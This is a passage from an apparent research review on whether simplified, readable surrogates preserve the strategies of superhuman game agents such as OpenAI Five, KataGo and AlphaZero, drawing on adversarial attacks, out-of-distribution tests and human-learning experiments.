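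As with king safety in AlphaZero, researchers could test this by changing the part of the hidden state that predicts an attack on one tower and checking whether the heroes go somewhere else.

Even if correct, a forecast of a real plan would preserve only some information about the agent's moves, and not the reasons for them. A player who knows that the team will attack the middle tower in 55 seconds still does not know why that tower is a better target than another. The forecast does help a player follow the game, and it provides one thing Andrulis and colleagues asked for, a projection of future states.

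The predicted chance of winning has the same limitation. When the teams chose heroes for the first game against OG, the humans' first choice raised OpenAI Five's estimate of its own chances from 52.8% to 65.1%. A reader can tell from the increase that the choice was bad, but not why. The agent also rated the hero Earthshaker much lower than human players do. Berner and colleagues explain that the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so a player who concluded from the rating that the hero is weak would be mistaking a flaw in the agent for a fact about Dota 2.

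### What players say they learned

The best-known testimony comes from William "Blitz" Lee, whom Andrulis and colleagues describe as one of the world's best players. He said OpenAI Five had introduced "a type of play style that we pretty much just copy now", but the quoted remark does not name a tactic. OpenAI's paper lists him as a commentator, an adviser on the game and a member of a team that played against the program in an August 2018 exhibition, so he knew the program well but was not an independent observer.

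Berner and colleagues report that, compared with human players, OpenAI Five moved heroes around the map more often, used up items and powerful abilities sooner, and was more willing to attack with a badly injured hero when the risk was worth it. People can read this description and try the habits themselves, so it works as a very simple surrogate, but nobody has measured how much of the agent's strength it preserves.

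Some of OpenAI Five's habits may not suit human players. The program receives all its information at once, whereas a person has to click around the screen to find it. It also reacts in 217 milliseconds on average. Attacking with an injured hero may be sound only for a player who can judge exactly who will survive.

Players may have copied OpenAI Five's use of buybacks, in which a player pays gold to revive a dead hero at once, but no named professional seems to have publicly said they did. Human-written rules controlled the program's buybacks until December 2018, and the paper's acknowledgements credit Adam Michalik with a "buyback saving strategy". Anyone who copied a buyback from the August 2018 matches was therefore copying a human-written rule. The network had taken over these decisions by the time it played OG.

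OpenAI reports that a semi-professional tester surprised Arteezy, a leading professional, with a strategy learned from OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota 2 program. Arteezy said another player, Paparazi, had once used it against him. The tester had learned a useful strategy that was uncommon among human players but already known.

OG's world championship win in August 2019, after its loss to OpenAI Five that April, is weak evidence of a larger effect. The team had already won the title in 2018, before it played the program. According to Player.One, the return of Anathan "ana" Pham in March 2019 also restored the previous year's winning line-up.

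In a later interview, OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, credited both titles to a playing style that OG had taken from Team Liquid. Dot Esports' *KuroKy reveals how N0tail and OG ‘stole’ their playstyle* reports that Liquid's former captain agreed and said that OG had developed the style further. This is also testimony given years later, and it does not rule out a small contribution from OpenAI Five. But the only evidence for such a contribution is the order of events, and the championship used a far larger pool of heroes than the match against the program.

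Match records could provide a better test. Researchers could count how often professionals used a particular tactic before and after April 2019, but they would have to account for game updates, which also change how people play.

### The public Arena matches

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, its record was 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0%.

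The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes, and that there were allegations of cheating. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, while Player.One counts 22. According to GamesBeat, 63% of the winning players held the game's highest rank.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the human wins. If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, ten wins in a row would practically never happen, so this team had probably found a real weakness. ONE Esports attributes the team's streak to split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack buildings in several places instead of gathering for one large fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large fights, and at one stage of training its heroes preferred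 to stay in a single group. The ten games were only 0.14% of the competitive games in Arena, so a surrogate could miss this weakness and still have very high average agreement with OpenAI Five.

Other attempts to exploit the program failed. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unusual line-up to exploit weaknesses it thought it had seen, but still lost. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said after Arena that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. He may be right, since split-pushing takes skill and coordination, but the win rate alone does not show this, because most teams had only a few days to practise against the program and many may never have tried the strategy.

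## Tests against opponents and positions outside ordinary play

In Arena, the public had four days to look for a weakness in OpenAI Five, but a trained program can look for much longer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The best of these programs won nearly every game, although human amateurs can beat it.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

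Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed version of KataGo, whereas in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. The attacking program learned only from its own moves. It could evaluate any position with KataGo's network but had no access to the weights. Its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies as if it were choosing the moves itself.

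The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played an early version without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the researchers switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a second attacker. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

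| Lines KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 lines per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching more lines makes the attack harder, but it is not a practical defence, because searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The attacker searched only 600 lines per move and was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

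Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the game records. Without computer help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

Here, a network's strategy still worked after simplification. A person extracted it from game records and used it to beat a superhuman program, which no human can do reliably by playing well. However, the strategy works only against opponents with this weakness.

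### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, a version that searched only 32 lines per move beat the original attacker in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move.

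Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on hand-made positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other. The third was a different type of network. New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Lines searched by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
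|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used rings, which differed slightly in their own shape or in the shape of the group inside. Human players find every variant about equally easy to answer. Another attacker found a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 lines.

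The third defence was designed to test an explanation by David Wu. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which would then fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore these positions.

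The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. Against the defender from the nine rounds, an attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games at 512 lines but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 42% in the table needed 26% of the defender's computing power. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but that protection did not extend to the next variant.

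The weakness may still exist. In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo, said that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to play very badly, even after giving them nine stones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). There are no game records with the remark to show which programs he meant.

### Consequences for surrogates and for the word "superhuman"

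A surrogate fitted to KataGo's ordinary games would have very few examples of large rings, so it could miss this weakness while its average agreement with KataGo barely fell, as with split-pushing against OpenAI Five. It might defend the ring correctly, because a simple rule such as "rescue any large group that is running out of empty neighbouring points" has no exception for rings. An engineer would welcome the improvement, but an inspector who read that rule would wrongly conclude that KataGo protects its large groups.

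It is hard to predict whether a copy will share a weakness. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. Attacks that beat KataGo's latest network worked well against one earlier version but not against a much older one. A readable surrogate would differ from KataGo far more than these programs do, and neither team attacked one.

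The attack also shows that a single scale cannot always measure playing strength. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would make the attacker by far the strongest Go player in the world. But amateurs beat the attacker, even though they lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo.

"Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's results against people who play ordinary Go, and in that sense it is still accurate. Before his match in July 2026, Shin Jinseo said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. After winning with a two-stone head start, he told reporters that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). By contrast, Pelrine, who knew the trick, could give an earlier version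 of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

A simplified model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs that the original handles well. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified one part of a trained network at a time and measured how often its predictions changed.

Their first networks learned to close nested brackets. For example, the right continuation after "( [ ]" is ")". The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network finds the matching bracket using attention. It describes each position by a list of numbers, compares the lists, and gives the most weight to the earlier positions that match best.

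Friedman and colleagues simplified it in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences, a technique called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
- They left the lists alone but gave all the weight to the single best match.

With the first method, four numbers per list were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight numbers per list did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The simplified lists seem to keep coarse facts, such as whether the depth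 is odd or even, and lose finer ones that matter only in harder cases.

The third simplification matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore match the original on one test of unfamiliar data but not on another, and it can make the original seem less or more accurate than it is.

The researchers also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on other programming languages. The gap between results in Java and in other languages varied with the task and the part of the network they simplified. After they simplified a part that apparently copies words from earlier in the code, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Most other gaps were smaller, and deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference.

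These networks were small, and none of them played a game. The experiments also left most of each network intact, whereas a surrogate replaces all of it. The same cause could still apply to Go. Wang and colleagues found that a few of the numbers in one layer of KataGo's network differ greatly between a position with a ring and an almost identical position without one. If those numbers hardly vary in ordinary games, a method that keeps only what varies most would discard them, and the simplified model would not have the weakness.

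### A chess student on unusual positions

The closest test of a game player comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a student with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move without search, using Ruoss and colleagues' dataset. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up 0.43% of the data. They then tested the student on such positions and on others even further from its training data.

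| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The student kept most of its ability to move pieces correctly there, and even on boards crowded with knights. Its agreement with Stockfish fell much further, but some of those disagreements probably didn't weaken its play, because several moves are about equally good at the start of a game and a player with three queens can often win in many ways. Puzzles give a fairer comparison because each has a single solution, and on puzzles agreement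 fell by less than three percentage points.

The drop in performance was larger in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the student in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, levels 0 to 4. In standard chess it came third of six, 115 rating points above level 2. In Chess960 it came fifth, 124 points below level 2. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. Black wins at Horde by capturing every pawn, a goal that was absent from the student's training, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black.

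Illegal moves may account for part of the drop. During the tournaments, 99.92% of the student's moves in standard chess were legal, compared with 99.36% in Chess960. If errors are independent, a player who makes 40 moves per game would attempt at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games and 23% of Chess960 games.

The drop also depended on the opponents. On Lichess, where the student played both people and programs, its rating was 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides. Stockfish calculates the consequences of its moves in either game. A copy without search can therefore look almost as good at Chess960 as at standard chess when it plays people, even though it has lost much of Stockfish's adaptability.

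This student was fairly weak, rated above about half of Lichess players in standard chess, so a stronger one might lose less.

### Poker strategies from simplified games

In the small poker game, a tree with low error could still be highly exploitable. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula for exploitability:

e(π) = (1/n) × Σ [max u(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − u(π)]

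The sum runs over the n players, π is the set of strategies they use, and u is player i's expected winnings. The maximum is what player i could expect to win by switching to the best strategy π′ᵢ while the others keep their strategies π₋ᵢ. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and both choose rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. On average, they break even. If one switches to always playing paper, that player wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 per round, so the original strategy's exploitability is 0.1. Average results can hide this weakness because a player who favors rock still breaks even against someone with the same habit or someone who chooses at random.

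Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found the same problem on a large scale. The best programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold 'em used strategies computed in a simplified version of the game. This version allowed only a few bet sizes and grouped hands of similar strength and prospects, so the program played them alike. During a real game, the program looked up the most similar situation in the simplified one.

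To test these strategies, Lisý and Bowling built an opponent that asks the program what it would do with every possible hand. After each action, it uses the answers to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then chooses its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. For example, the expected gain from calling is

(chance of winning) × (pot) − (chance of losing) × (cost of the call)

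If an opponent has a 40% chance of winning a pot of 10 chips and must pay 5 chips to call, calling gains 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 chip on average. Folding gains nothing, so the opponent calls.

The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In each hand, one player must bet the big blind and the other must bet half as much, and the players alternate between the two roles. A player who folds every hand therefore loses 750 per hand on average.

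| Strategy | Largest measured loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Fold every hand | 750 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,789 |
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5,062 |

Each program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. The true losses may be higher, because the tailored opponent looks only one action ahead. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 computer poker championship, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. All three simplified the game in much the same way, and none was built to look for the errors this causes, so the tournament compared programs with similar weaknesses.

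Grouping hands caused most of the loss, since the programs lost heavily even to an opponent that used only bet sizes their simplified games almost always included. Another program distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes. The best opponent limited to the same bets would have won 90 thousandths per hand from it, while an opponent free to use other bets won 2,403.

These strategies are good evidence about simplification, even though they were not readable and nobody had extracted them from a stronger agent. Their errors came from treating different situations as the same, which any short rule list must also do. The tailored opponent could look up the program's strategy for every hand, which a human could not do. Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee good results against ordinary opponents, since Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot but lost to it in the championship.

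### What to test besides average agreement

Friedman and colleagues' third simplification passed some of their tests and failed another, so a claim that a surrogate is faithful needs separate results for several kinds of unfamiliar position. For a Go surrogate, the tests could include games against attackers, games against very weak players and games from unusual starting positions. Researchers could also search automatically for positions where the surrogate's move and the agent's differ most in value. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a similar method, MADRID, which finds situations where an agent errs and does not require training an attacker.

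An inspector should also play known attackers against the surrogate. If an attack beats the agent, a faithful surrogate should lose to it in the same way. The inspector should check any fault seen only in the surrogate against the agent, as was necessary for the fault in the toy Pong tree.

If the surrogate will replace the agent, researchers should train a new opponent against it. Testing a copy against a perfect player is not enough, according to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), which tested copied strategies in a game with about 4 trillion states. A copy that has memorised the expert's games may still be easy to beat if an opponent first forces it into unfamiliar positions. The paper therefore builds an opponent to exploit the copy's errors.

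People who prepare by memorising a program's moves can have the same trouble. In the first game of Shin's match, KataGo played a second move that humans rarely choose. Shin thought the move lost about a point, but he told reporters it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost the game.

Training such an opponent can take fairly little compute, because a fixed surrogate does not adapt. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used small networks to attack Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. They won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones, which is evidence that training had made Solly harder to exploit. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attacker might succeed. In toy Pong, a theorem prover could check every permitted starting state, but no comparable check exists for a full game of Go.

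## Experiments on whether people can learn the strategies

If an explanation preserves the reasons behind an agent's play, people who study it should play better in positions they have never seen. Dota 2 professionals have said they learned from OpenAI Five, and titled chess players chose BinProp's explanations slightly more often than the alternatives, but these reports and preferences don't measure whether anyone's play improved.

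When researchers do measure improvement, what it shows depends on what the learners studied. A short description of a strategy, like a surrogate, gives learners only the information it contains. People who study an agent's moves in example positions may notice a pattern that nobody has written down, and people who practise with the full engine can use it to analyse any position. Only learning from a short description directly tests whether simplification preserved the strategy, though learning from examples or the engine can still show whether people can grasp the strategy at all.

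### Finding ideas that AlphaZero has and people may lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations, given by a list of weights v. As in McGrath and colleagues' probes, the weighted sum v · z of the activations z scores how strongly the concept is present in a position.

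McGrath and colleagues had chosen their concepts first, but Schut and colleagues let AlphaZero's search supply them. When the search ends, AlphaZero has a line of play it prefers and others it has rejected. The researchers looked for the direction with the smallest total weight that satisfies, at every step t of the line,

v · z(preferred line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t)

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.3 in the preferred line and 0.2 and 0.3 in the rejected one. The weights 1 and 0 give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first number may represent something the plan is meant to increase. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The real layers have up to 16,384 numbers, and keeping the total weight small sets most of the weights to zero.

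Schut and colleagues chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned near the end of its training. Many of the directions still described familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter kept concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, the researchers collected further positions that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

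Students trained on a concept's examples learned it faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, they also improved more on random test positions, so the examples may have taught good chess in general as well as the concept.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in which the activations vary across grandmasters' games and, separately, across AlphaZero's own games. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set of directions and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing the filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. It doesn't rule out that some grandmasters know the idea but rarely get to use it.

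### The four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's top lines, and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
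|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six, and have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, the sacrifice would lose. A surrogate that counted only material and visible threats would reject this plan. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

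The experiment had no control group. Grandmasters who had spent the same time on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles might have improved too, perhaps just by learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong look for unusual ideas anyway. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with four per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder.

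Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that fit those figures have a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual calculation. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance with a standard error of 0.32, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with 0.12.

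The scores also measure how often grandmasters chose the AI's move in selected positions, so they don't show how much worse their other moves were or whether the training improved anyone's results in games.

The main limitation for surrogates is that nobody wrote the concepts down. The researchers could only loosely describe the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre, as using tactical threats for long-term aims, and that description fits much of good chess. They also linked the concept statistically to known ones such as space and recapture. The grandmasters learned from examples and formed their own understanding. Their scores are some evidence that people can absorb ideas from a superhuman player, but not that those ideas fit into a short, readable model.

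### Engine plans in words

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested written descriptions. They used Stockfish 16 to build a small tree of moves for a chess puzzle, containing the solver's best move, the opponent's three best replies, the solver's best answer to each, and so on. A language model then turned the tree into a short paragraph.

To test a description, they gave it to a player and had the player solve the puzzle. A player can memorise the expected line and still go wrong when the opponent does something else, so the test includes other replies. After each of the player's moves, it considers up to three replies by the opponent and asks the player to answer each one. It then continues with whichever reply the player handled worst. At the end, Stockfish evaluates the position, and a formula converts the evaluation to a chance of winning:

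score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

Here c is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn gives a score of 0.59.

Thirty university students each solved 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book. They had no help with ten, got the book's printed solution for another ten, and got a description written by OpenAI's o3 model for the rest. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that, across the group, each one appeared under all three conditions.

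| Help | Score, three replies tested | Score, main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| o3's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

On the main line alone, o3's description closed 56% of the gap between unaided and perfect play, but with three replies tested it closed about 27%. The students could therefore follow the expected moves much better than they could adapt the plan. The book's solutions were usually shorter but remained more effective against other replies. In one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White gives up the queen because a knight fork will win it back. The model's version lists the answers to three replies and mistakes a black knight for a pawn.

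Cui and colleagues also tested language models as players on 100 Lichess puzzles, which let them compare the written description with the engine's tree.

| Information given to the player | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| o3's description of the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Perfect play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

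Describing the tree in words kept 83% of the improvement that the tree itself gave o3, and 95% of what it gave gpt-oss-120b, a weaker OpenAI model. The names of the concepts did not help o3 at all, and helped the weaker model much less than a plan did. Like the tactical rules of Krishnan and Martens, these names leave out the consequences of a move.

Language models are an unreliable substitute for human readers, though. On the book's puzzles with three replies tested, o3 did better with a description by o3 than with the book's solution, while the students did better with the book's solution. The reader's ability also matters. In Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.453 when given the engine's tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.651.

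These results come closest to testing a surrogate on human chess players, but each description covers only one puzzle. The students could read it throughout the puzzle, and nobody tested them later on a different position with the same idea. Someone can follow "take on d5, then check with the knight" without learning when such a sacrifice works. The puzzles also came from a children's book with its own solutions, so the plans were well within human understanding, even though a superhuman engine had computed them. The experiment shows that a written description can convey an engine's plan for a few moves, but it does not test a strategy that people had failed to find.

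### A flowchart for a planning task

A general rule has to work in cases its reader has not seen. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) tested general rules written as flowcharts. In their task, people click to uncover rewards hidden along several routes, paying a little for each click, and then choose a route. The hard part is deciding where to click and when to stop. A computer worked out a strategy, and an algorithm converted it to a flowchart that a person could follow.

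The median score was 6.20 for people given the flowchart and 4.00 for a control group without it, or 66.5% and 42.9% of what the optimal strategy would earn. The flowchart therefore closed about 41% of the gap between the control group's score and the optimal one. About 58% of people with the flowchart made clicks that matched the strategy's more than half the time, compared with 10% of the control group. A quarter of the flowchart group matched it more than 80% of the time, and nobody in the control group did.

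This is stronger evidence about simplification than the grandmaster experiment, because the help was a compact rule and a control group played without it. The computed strategy was also better than the one most people used on their own, so a readable description can teach people part of a strategy better than theirs. Most people still departed from the flowchart often, which may explain much of the remaining shortfall. Having a computer follow the flowchart exactly would show how much of the strategy the flowchart itself had lost.

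The task is much closer to the small solvable games than to Go because it has no opponent and the researchers could compute the best strategy. Teaching material for the bishop-and-knight ending in chess also relies on being able to compute the best strategy.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years, and their games show what long practice with the full engine can do. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen, and the two estimates were compared. The analysis used 58 billion simulated game patterns.

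Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and such moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to drop traditional strategies and explore new ones.

The timing of improvements in human Go play suggests that the engines themselves helped more than AlphaGo's published games. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, in which move quality stayed about level until a free engine came out in early 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained more. The review also describes a natural experiment with Go players in the South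 Korean army, who had no access to the engine. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also limit practice in other ways, so lack of access may not fully explain the difference.

Players can make better moves without understanding the game better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as an AlphaGo Zero-style program, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. A move copied from an engine at home counts as novel the first time somebody plays it, and it scores well because a similar engine evaluates it. Shin Jinseo's memorised corner sequence against KataGo would score very well on this measure.

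### How professionals handle complicated positions

A copied opening helps only until the opponent departs from it, so a change in how players handle the middle of the game would suggest that they had learned something broader. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change by measuring "strategic tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another.

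Their method treats each connected group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. KataGo estimates who will own each part of the board. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, run KataGo again, and record how the estimates change around each group and area. They repeat this with other random stones. Two groups have a strong link if their prospects tend to change together, if they are close to each other, and if they have few empty neighbouring points left. Links between groups and contested areas also depend on the area's size.

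The tension λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it grows when many parts of the network are strongly linked to each other. For example, with four groups and links of strength 0.5, λ₁ is 0.5 if the groups form two separate pairs and 1.5 if every group is linked to every other. In the second case, a move that affects one group can change the prospects of all the others.

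Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional tournament games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. For each period, they computed the average tension at each of the first 200 moves and added up the averages. The total was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. The tension in professionals' games after 2016 was close to that in Leela Zero's, which was slightly higher in the middle of the game.

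High tension alone does not indicate skill. Random moves produced more tension than professional play, and beginners produced even more, because they fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups. Among amateurs, tension falls as rank rises. Cerioli and colleagues therefore argue that a general improvement in skill alone cannot explain the increase among professionals. When they compared games by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, modern professionals were close to the engines and far from beginners and random play. Most of the professionals' shift towards the engines came from an increase in captures.

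The data show that play changed, but they don't establish the title's claim that AI taught people. The increase began about eight years before AlphaGo, when no program could beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early search-based programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little reason to copy much weaker programs. Something else must have started the trend and may have continued after 2016. The peak in 2016–2019 is more consistent with an effect of AI, but the study did not compare players who used engines with players who didn't, and changes in the mix of players and tournaments could also affect the averages.

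The study also covers AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. In KataGo's analysis, AlphaGo's largest gain in winning chances from a single move came at move 50, and tension peaked at move 75. This supports David Wu's view that move 37 itself changed the evaluation very little.

### Improvement within the human range

No learner in these experiments reached superhuman play. Even after training, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's solutions. Professional Go players have improved with engines, but *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that none has ever had an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals make more and more errors as balanced games approach the late middlegame,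 while tournament programs seem to keep their error rates low. The professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still play those positions worse than programs do.

An explanation can convey an engine's superhuman strategy even if its readers still lose to the engine. Engines are strong partly because they examine thousands of continuations, and no description can give a reader that ability. A grandmaster could understand exactly why the pawn on h6 makes the queen sacrifice work, use the idea correctly in a new position, and still lose to AlphaZero by miscalculating twenty moves later. A fairer test of an explanation is whether its readers find good moves that strong players had previously missed. The grandmasters did this in some positions after studying examples, but nobody has run the same test with a readable surrogate instead of examples.
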